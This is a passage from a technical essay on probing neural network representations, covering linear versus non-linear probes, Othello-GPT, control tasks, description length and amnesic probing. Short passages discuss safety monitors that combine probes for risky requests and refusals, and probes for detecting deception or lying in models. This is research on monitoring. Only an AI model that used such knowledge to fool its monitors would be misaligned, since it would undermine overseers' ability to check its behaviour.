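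Probing accuracy can be above chance even when there is no usable information. A linear classifier that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 matches "a XOR b" on three of the four inputs, so a probe can reach 75% accuracy from C1 even though C1 has no linearly usable information about XOR. The linear criterion is also more lenient than the XOR case suggests. A linear probe can read 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of a and b from C1, including "a AND b", which has no entry of its own, and it can also read 14 from C2. All 16 pass the mutual information criterion, so restricting the reader to linear probes excludes only two functions for each code.

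### Subtracting what a baseline already provides

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a word-only baseline by training one probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score from BERT's. This penalises a state for lacking anything that the baseline has. Suppose a state records a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it, as with "love", which may be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe would do worse on this state than on the word itself. The difference would be negative, even though the state holds exactly the information that the word lacks.

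Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One probe sees B and H together, and the other sees B with zeros in place of H. The difference estimates the conditional V-information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Z \mid B) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid B, H)$$

They tested linear probes on RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, using its layer of fixed word vectors as the baseline. With the older subtraction, information about part of speech appeared to decay in the later layers. They found with conditional probing that only the part already available from the word vectors decayed, while the information added by context persisted much deeper into the network. In ELMo, an earlier model with two context-sensitive layers, the older subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and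 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop disappeared. Conditional probing did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

The method still depends on the family of probes. If the baseline is a and the state is b, the two together determine Z, but a linear probe on both predicts Z no better than a linear probe on a alone.

### A reader with limited data

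V-information assumes that the reader has found the best predictor in the family, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop this assumption. Both had worked on the earlier argument for the biggest probe, and they now measure what an agent can gain from H after seeing a particular dataset d of N examples:

$$I_\theta(H \to Z \mid d_N) = \mathrm{Ent}_\theta(Z \mid d_N) - \mathrm{Ent}_\theta(Z \mid H, d_N)$$

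The agent starts with a prior over the parameters θ of its model and updates it on the data. Each term is the average surprise of its predictions on new cases from the true distribution, and Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the terms. As the data grow, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's model can express the true distribution, and V-information if it can't. With less data it may be negative, because the agent can overfit to H and predict worse with H than without it.

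They plotted the measure against the number of examples in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using neural networks with up to two hidden layers as agents. With few examples of English dependency labels, BERT and related models gave negative values, while the smaller fastText vectors gave positive ones. For parts of speech, random word vectors gave much lower values than fastText at first, but the gap slowly closed as the number of examples grew, since both kinds of vector identify the word.

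Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to admit only linear probes, and prefer to limit the data. But their measure still requires a choice, of the agent's prior instead of the probe family, and the prior matters just as much. An agent that keeps a separate tally of Z for each of the four possible states learns Z equally fast from C1 and C2, because it ignores how the states are arranged. A small neural network whose prior favours small weights would learn Z faster from C2.

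### The case for linear readers

Most researchers choose linear probes, partly because a typical network layer multiplies its input by a matrix before applying a non-linear function to each result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that this makes features stored as directions "linearly accessible" to the next layer, which could not pick out a non-linearly stored feature in one step.

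Linear readers also take little compute to train and evaluate. For a linear family with bounded weights and inputs, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in V-information estimated from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, a far better guarantee than any available for mutual information. In a transformer, the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a researcher can split a linear probe's score into a contribution from each.

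In some cases a more powerful probe makes little difference. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used both linear probes and networks with 256 hidden neurons to predict the locations of places and the dates of events, and the networks barely improved R² on any dataset or model. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate but left the comparisons between models and layers unchanged.

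In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture makes linear representations necessary. Attention moves information between positions through linear maps, and another linear map turns the final state into scores for the next word. They prove that any feature decoded through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because its definition of a feature already requires linear decodability. It does not cover features that the network reads through its non-linear layers.

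In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output map with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%. The new output network did not require linear structure in those states, and the model developed it only in some runs. In those runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier work had found in ordinary transformers, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

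Lee and Kondor (2026) make a more abstract argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Suppose two models have linear output maps and no redundant dimensions, and give the same output scores for every input. Then an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) converts one model's final states into the other's. Lee and Kondor argue that a good family of probes should be able to read the same properties from both models, so the family must stay the same under affine changes of coordinates. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. The only nontrivial families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to a given degree.

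Linear probes have degree 1. Probes of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of activations, which is enough to read Z from C1 because a XOR b = a + b − 2ab. In a similar test, Lee and Kondor encoded two binary values in a 64-dimensional vector and tested whether probes could tell if the values were equal. Linear probes scored 50.1% and quadratic probes scored 100%.

Safety monitoring can involve similar targets. A monitor may need to flag both harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which is an XOR of "risky request" and "refusal". A linear combination of two probes' scores gave a ranking score of 0.906, where guessing gives 0.5, and including the product of the two scores raised it to 0.976.

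The argument doesn't show that networks avoid other formats. The set of neural-network probes with a fixed number of hidden neurons is also stable under affine changes. The argument excludes this set only by requiring that the probes form a linear space, since the sum of two such probes generally needs a wider network. The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the middle layers, which people probe most, may have different symmetries.

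### The case against

After the matrix multiplication, a layer applies a non-linear function, and the next layer can combine the outputs, so two layers are enough to compute an XOR. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that features are stored linearly from the claim that the network can read them linearly. It proves that linear readers could access exponentially many features, but notes that a layer with d neurons contains only d linear probes. It suggests that each layer must therefore do more than extract individual features.

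Networks also store some features in formats other than a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including days of the week on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, numbers on a spiral in several models during addition, and token positions on concentric shells in a small recurrent network.

Some of these formats are harder for a linear probe to read than others. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) notes that its first version prompted discussion of the difference between non-linear and multi-dimensional features. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, representing them takes two dimensions, but a straight line can still separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe can tell Monday from the rest. Concentric shells are harder because the probe needs the distance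 from the centre, which no weighted sum of the coordinates gives.

The survey also describes a mismatch between theory and experiment. The theorems that predict linear structure mostly concern the final layer, but probes and interventions usually work best in the middle of the network, and most of the non-linear examples come from the final layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch. It counts against the idea that linear probes succeed because of the output map.

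*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested several decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state, recovered the answer in 61 of them, and a version with adjusted scales and offsets recovered it in one more. A two-layer network recovered the answer in five of the remaining ten, and no decoder recovered it in the other five. The network's five successes are weak evidence for a non-linear format, because both simpler decoders relied on the output matrix and a freely trained linear probe might have worked as well. The five failures don't show that the answer was absent, because the two-layer network is also limited in what it can extract.

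### The same choice when comparing two networks

Whether two representations count as alike also depends on the reader. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measure how well a map from a chosen family can reconstruct each representation from the other, and use the R² of the worse direction as the similarity score.

An affine map from either of C1 and C2 to the other can reconstruct a perfectly and the other entry not at all. Since the two entries have equal variance, the similarity is 0.5. Allowing quadratic maps raises it to 1. Almudévar and Ortega prove that enlarging the family of maps never lowers the score, and they confirmed this in 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers. They also found that two standard similarity measures, CKA and RSA, closely track the score for maps that only rotate and rescale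 (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). Using either measure therefore means choosing a rather strict reader, perhaps unintentionally. The experiments did not include transformers.

Almudévar and Ortega regard having to choose a family as a design freedom, while Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Both views imply that the choice should depend on the claim. If the claim is about what a monitor that uses little compute can detect, the reader should be that monitor. If it is about what the network itself could use, the reader should be any function the layers above H can compute, and a linear probe is only a convenient stand-in for those functions.

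### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute over readers concerns a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, in order, and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty.

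Linear probes did badly and two-layer probes did very well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but changed the labels. Its probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

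| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the two-layer probe had with the old ones. The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for each if we swap the colours, so "mine" and "yours" are enough to predict them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, found the same pattern, even in a network with one layer.

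Nanda speculates in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an informal account of the work, that the two-layer probe read two linear features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and computed their XOR. This is the two-bit example with code C1. A disc is black if exactly one of the two features is true, which no linear reader can compute. The error rates fit this explanation. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the linear probes' error rate.

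Both teams also changed the board state inside the network. Li and colleagues used gradient descent through the two-layer probe, which cut the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector at each layer, which cut the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

Othello-GPT also shows an advantage of V-information over mutual information. When Li and colleagues trained two-layer probes on a copy of the network with random weights, the error rate never fell below 25.4%. Mutual information with the board would barely differ between the trained and random networks, since both receive the same moves and probably preserve them, but usable information differs greatly.

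### What a failed probe shows

Li and colleagues' linear probes correctly showed that the colour of a disc was not linearly readable in Othello-GPT, but this did not imply that the network had no linear representation of the board. A negative result rules out only one family of readers for one quantity, at one place in the network and on one set of inputs. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation to specify the model, location, feature and data. Changing the data alone would have reversed the Othello-GPT result. Nanda found that a linear probe for black and white is nearly perfect if trained only on odd moves or only on even ones, because the same player is then always to move.

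Being free to change labels also makes it too easy to defend the idea that networks store everything linearly. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second may be the more natural quantity for a network that computes gravity. A new label therefore needs support from something other than the probe's score. Nanda and colleagues supported theirs with the interventions and by finding some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

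A probe for truth could fail in the same way as the probe for black discs. Suppose a chatbot is writing dialogue for an honest character and a liar, and its state records who is speaking and whether the line suits that character. A line is false if the liar says it and it suits him, or if the honest character says it and it doesn't suit her, so its truth is an XOR of the two features. A linear probe trained on the whole dialogue would find almost nothing, and an auditor might conclude that the model doesn't track which lines are true. Separate probes trained on each character's lines would show that it does.

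## Can control tasks and description length separate what is encoded from what the probe learned?

A probe can also succeed because of its own training. Researchers train it on thousands of labelled examples, and if the network's state identifies the input, a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling of those inputs, even one unrelated to how the network organises them. Anyone who wants to learn about the network, and not only about its input, therefore has to find out how much of the score comes from that training. People who think the best probe is always preferable don't see the probe's ability to learn arbitrary labellings as a problem.

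### Random labels for whole words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to measure how well a probe does when it can only memorise. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that linguists labelled by hand with 45 tags.

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word, using the real frequencies of the tags.
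3. Relabel the text, so that every occurrence of a word gets that word's random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same states with the new labels, and test it on new sentences.

If "dog" happens to draw "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere. This tells the probe nothing about "cat", so it has to memorise the words one by one. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

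$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Many papers use a simpler control that shuffles the labels among individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification task, and average accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance. But any probe, however large, should score at chance on this control, because nothing it learns from shuffled labels carries over to the test set. The result helps rule out a bug in the experiment, but it doesn't measure how much the probe memorises.

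Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo. The accuracies in the table are percentages, and the probe's hidden layer has 1,000 neurons unless the table gives another number.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one is much better at memorising, so its extra 0.1 points are poor evidence of non-linear structure in ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made the probe far more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

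The two probes also made different mistakes. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, but the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a single category.

In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control task gave each word one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the grammatical task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

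### Two layers in opposite orders

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers and an untrained layer that took ELMo's word vectors as input. These are the results for linear probes on part-of-speech tagging.

| State | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

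The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, and the second by 5.4 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and use it as a shortcut to the tag. That may be right, but the second layer's lead in selectivity comes entirely from its control score, which is 6.0 points lower. A layer that lost information about which word it had received, but kept the same information about tags, would also gain selectivity. Selectivity therefore doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

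The two-bit example shows how much selectivity depends on the probe. The control task treats each of the four inputs as a word and labels it by coin flip. A probe that works as a lookup table can learn all 16 possible labellings, so it scores 100% on both the real and control tasks and has a selectivity of 0 for both codes. A linear classifier can learn 14 of the 16 and gets three inputs out of four right on the other two, so its average control accuracy is 96.9%. On the real task, Z = a XOR b, it scores 100% from C2 and at most 75% from C1. Its selectivity is 3.1 points for C2 and −21.9 for C1. This correctly ranks C2 above C1, but the score for C2 is small because even a linear classifier can memorise most labellings of four words. Control tasks are more informative when there are far more words than the probe can easily memorise.

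### Charging for the probe

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that were both accurate and selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid the search by making the probe's complexity part of the score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a list of states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had her trained probe, the message length would be the probe's total loss, the sum of −log₂ p(z | h) over all the labels. Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

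In the variational code, she sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution α over the weights θ. She then chooses a distribution β over weights that work well, and the total cost is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(z_i\mid h_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, which increases with how precisely the weights must be specified.

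In the online code, Alice sends no weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training procedure. She sends the first t₁ labels without compression, which costs log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both of them train the probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, the cost is

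$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

A probe that learns slowly predicts the early blocks poorly, so encoding their labels takes more bits. These extra bits are how the online code accounts for what the probe had to learn.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The codelengths below are for the variational code, in kilobits. Layer 0 contains the fixed word vectors.

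| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. The variational method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need, leaving 55 and 35 in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags. The online code gave similar description lengths (96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the control tags).

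At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because a word's fixed vector determines its control tag but can't determine the real tag of a word like "love". Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Description length clarifies the disagreement about ELMo's layers but doesn't resolve it. Sending the real tags takes 85 kilobits from layer 1 and 103 from layer 2, while the gap between control and real tags is 385 kilobits at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2. Layer 1 is therefore better when judged by how easily a probe can learn parts of speech, and layer 2 is better when judged by how much easier this is than memorising words. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series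 model, looks for a probe that both shortens the code for the real labels and fails to compress the control labels.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the ranking can also depend on how many labels Alice sends. Their example, adapted to the two-bit case, compares C1 with a noisy copy of Z that is right 90% of the time. If Alice and Bob know the error rate, each label takes 0.47 bits given the noisy copy, however many she sends. Given C1, a lookup table takes 1 bit the first time each of the four states appears and nothing afterwards, so the total never exceeds 4 bits. On average, the noisy copy requires fewer bits for up to seven labels, and C1 requires fewer from eight onwards. Whitney and colleagues recommend fixing an acceptable loss first, then counting the examples or extra bits that a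 probe needs to reach it.

### What untrained networks add

Neither selectivity nor codelength on its own shows that training the network made a difference. Researchers test this by probing a copy of the network with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this with LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech, and 8 points behind on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained network and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

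Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. They trained more probes to predict those neighbours, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. We would expect this if random weights preserve the input without arranging it usefully.

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, the variational code took 483 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 273 with the first random layer and 209 with the first trained layer. Random mixing of context therefore accounted for 77% of the trained layer's improvement over word vectors (or 62% with the online code). The trained network usually had the shorter code. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), however, the variational code for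 the second layer was slightly shorter with random weights, at 54.3 kilobits compared with 56.8, although the online code was shorter with trained weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test trains probes on many random copies of a network and counts how many score at least as high as the probe on the trained network. In an experiment with 100 random copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model beat chance at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. The small dataset of 1,000 sentences may partly explain this. For parts of speech, only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random copies.

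The result of a random-network control depends on which weights the researcher randomises. The same paper probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places, and compared it with random copies that kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers lowered it to about 0.38, while adding the trained layers raised it slightly. Much of the apparent world model was therefore already in the vectors for the place names, and the comparison measured only what the later layers added.

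Probes can read some quantities from almost any network, even an untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and found that an untrained copy matched it to within 0.036 on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probe scores didn't reflect whatever training had achieved. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied a transformer trained to follow a chain of links for several steps, and found that probes on an untrained copy stayed within 0.008 of chance. The results probably differ because a molecule's properties can be read almost directly from the input, while the end of a chain has to be computed.

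### When the controls disagree

Zhu and Rudzicz tried to connect control tasks with the control functions of Pimentel and colleagues, which remove information from the state instead of changing the labels. A probe's loss is Ent(Z | H), the entropy of the label given the state, plus the probe's own error, so a low loss can come from an informative state or from a probe that has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz measured selectivity as the control loss minus the real loss, and concluded that control tasks and control functions measure information with almost the same error.

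Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of H. This isn't true of Hewitt and Liang's labels, because each word keeps the same random tag and a state that identifies the word also determines the tag. For such a state, the control loss consists only of the probe's own error on the control task, and the difference becomes

$$\text{error}_{\text{control}} - \left(\mathrm{Ent}(Z\mid H) + \text{error}_{\text{real}}\right)$$

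A perfect probe makes no errors on either task, so its selectivity would be zero or negative regardless of what the network had learned. Selectivity can be positive only because the probe is imperfect and predicts random labels less accurately than real ones.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also gave weak support for treating the two controls as equivalent. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the controls was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because accuracy and loss versions of the same control correlated about as weakly, between 0.06 and 0.18. A more natural conclusion is that all these criteria often favour different probes.

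Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control tasks can also give results that conflict with those from random networks. They wanted a method that learned less on its own than an ordinary probe, so they used GPT-2 as the classifier. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a sequence of vectors, placed in front of the sentence, so that the model's next-token prediction would give the right label. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in per cent.

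| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting is the least selective of the three methods, but it also seems to learn least on its own, because on a random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe can learn a control task. On random GPT-2, all three methods did worse on the control tags too, and prompting fell to 7.66%.

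Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that the added vectors adjust the model's activations as it runs, which works well in a trained model and poorly in a random one. If so, the method also uses the trained network's ability to learn new tasks. That makes it hard to compare with a probe, which reads a state without changing it.

### Controls for current models

A probe for parts of speech can use word identity as a shortcut, but other quantities need other controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used word-level controls for the distance between a word and the word it depends on. Selectivity rose steadily during the language models' training but stayed negative, because arbitrary labels attached to words were easier to decode than a distance that depends on the sentence. The same study also probed for the statistics of word sequences, using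 test sets that contained only new sequences. Memorising couldn't help, so the control score was below zero and selectivity was higher than the real score. Testing on new items, such as other cats and dogs in a brain-decoding experiment, already removes the problem that a control task is meant to measure.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to deal with a different shortcut. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. Each model first wrote out its reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas then copied the hidden state at each token into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run now gave the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe had to predict the label from the state alone, for questions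 it hadn't seen.

Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to check this.

- The **origin control** gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can learn it only by identifying positions.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the probe can no longer learn which states succeed.

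The table gives ranking scores averaged over the 25 tasks, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can identify positions to some extent, but position explains little of their success. They beat the within-position control in every task for both models, though only by 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe scored 0.524. Neither control accounts for question difficulty. Easy questions presumably have more recovering states, and shuffling labels across questions removes that pattern. Some of the selectivity may therefore come from recognising easy questions.

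Other recent controls also preserve a suspected shortcut while breaking the link to Z. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied quantities that change along a sequence, such as parity, and swapped whole series of labels between sequences. Control accuracy for parity stayed at about 0.50, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) added a control that predicts the label from short strings of characters in the text, without using the network.

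Probes for deception need similar care. Suppose a test set contains 50 scenarios, each in many paraphrases, and the model lies in half of them. A probe could memorise the scenarios, so a control should give each scenario a random label. Better still, the test set should contain only scenarios absent from the training set.

### What a selective probe supports

High selectivity shows that a probe of a stated kind, with a stated amount of data, learns Z from H more easily than it learns arbitrary labels attached to the same words or positions. If the probe also does much better than one trained on a random copy of the network, then training made Z easier to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, claims more than this evidence supports when it takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

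None of this shows that the network uses Z. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes are selective for whether copying a state into a different run of the model would rescue that run. The model has no obvious use for that quantity, since nobody copies its states between runs when it answers ordinary questions.

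## If a quantity can be decoded, does the network use it?

Suppose a network stores code C2 = (a, a XOR b) and outputs only a. A linear probe can read Z = a XOR b perfectly from the second entry. But the network doesn't use Z, because its output layer puts no weight on that entry. Flipping the entry leaves the output unchanged for all four inputs.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a network for which successful probes suggest the wrong algorithm. The network adds three whole numbers i, j and k, each between 0 and 9, and its three hidden neurons have the values i + j, i + j + k and k. Probes find i + j in one neuron and k in another, which seems to confirm that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, as a person might. But both of those neurons have an output weight of zero, and the output is a copy of the neuron that adds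 all three numbers at once.

Both networks have hand-chosen weights, so they show only that such cases are possible. Training might remove information that doesn't improve performance on the task.

### Training on data where a property can't help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it can't help a network choose between the three answers. They trained some networks on the subset and others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both kinds for tense, using new sentences in which it did vary. The probe's training and test sets had no verbs in common,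 so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them.

They repeated the experiment with pairs in which every subject was singular, and then with pairs in which every object was singular. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
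| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In three other architectures, holding the property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 3 points.

Much of the information came from the networks' word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probes for tense scored only about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. The filtering also relied on an automatic parser whose labels agreed with the standard ones for only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense verbs probably remained in the "past tense" data.

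Ravichander and colleagues avoided both problems with an artificial task. The network received two random strings of the letters a and b and had to determine whether they began with the same letter, which amounts to computing an XOR. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes detected it well above chance. When they shrank the network's state, it remained accurate on the task and the c became harder to detect. Networks with spare capacity apparently retain some information they don't need, and today's language models have a great deal of capacity.

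### Deleting what the probe reads

Retraining a large model on filtered data is rarely practical. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test for models that are already trained. If BERT relies on part of speech to predict words, deleting that information from its state should make its predictions worse. The method deletes a property Z as follows.

1. Train a linear probe, with weight matrix W, to predict Z from the state.
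2. Project the states onto the null space of W, which contains only the directions that the probe ignores.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and delete its directions too. Continue until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Feed the projected states to the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

Deleting any large part of a state may make predictions worse, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their results, with accuracies in percent, for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and without any deletion BERT was right 94% of the time.

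| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction, random directions deleted | Word prediction, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
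| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. Yet deleting this information slightly improved word prediction. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for deleting random directions.

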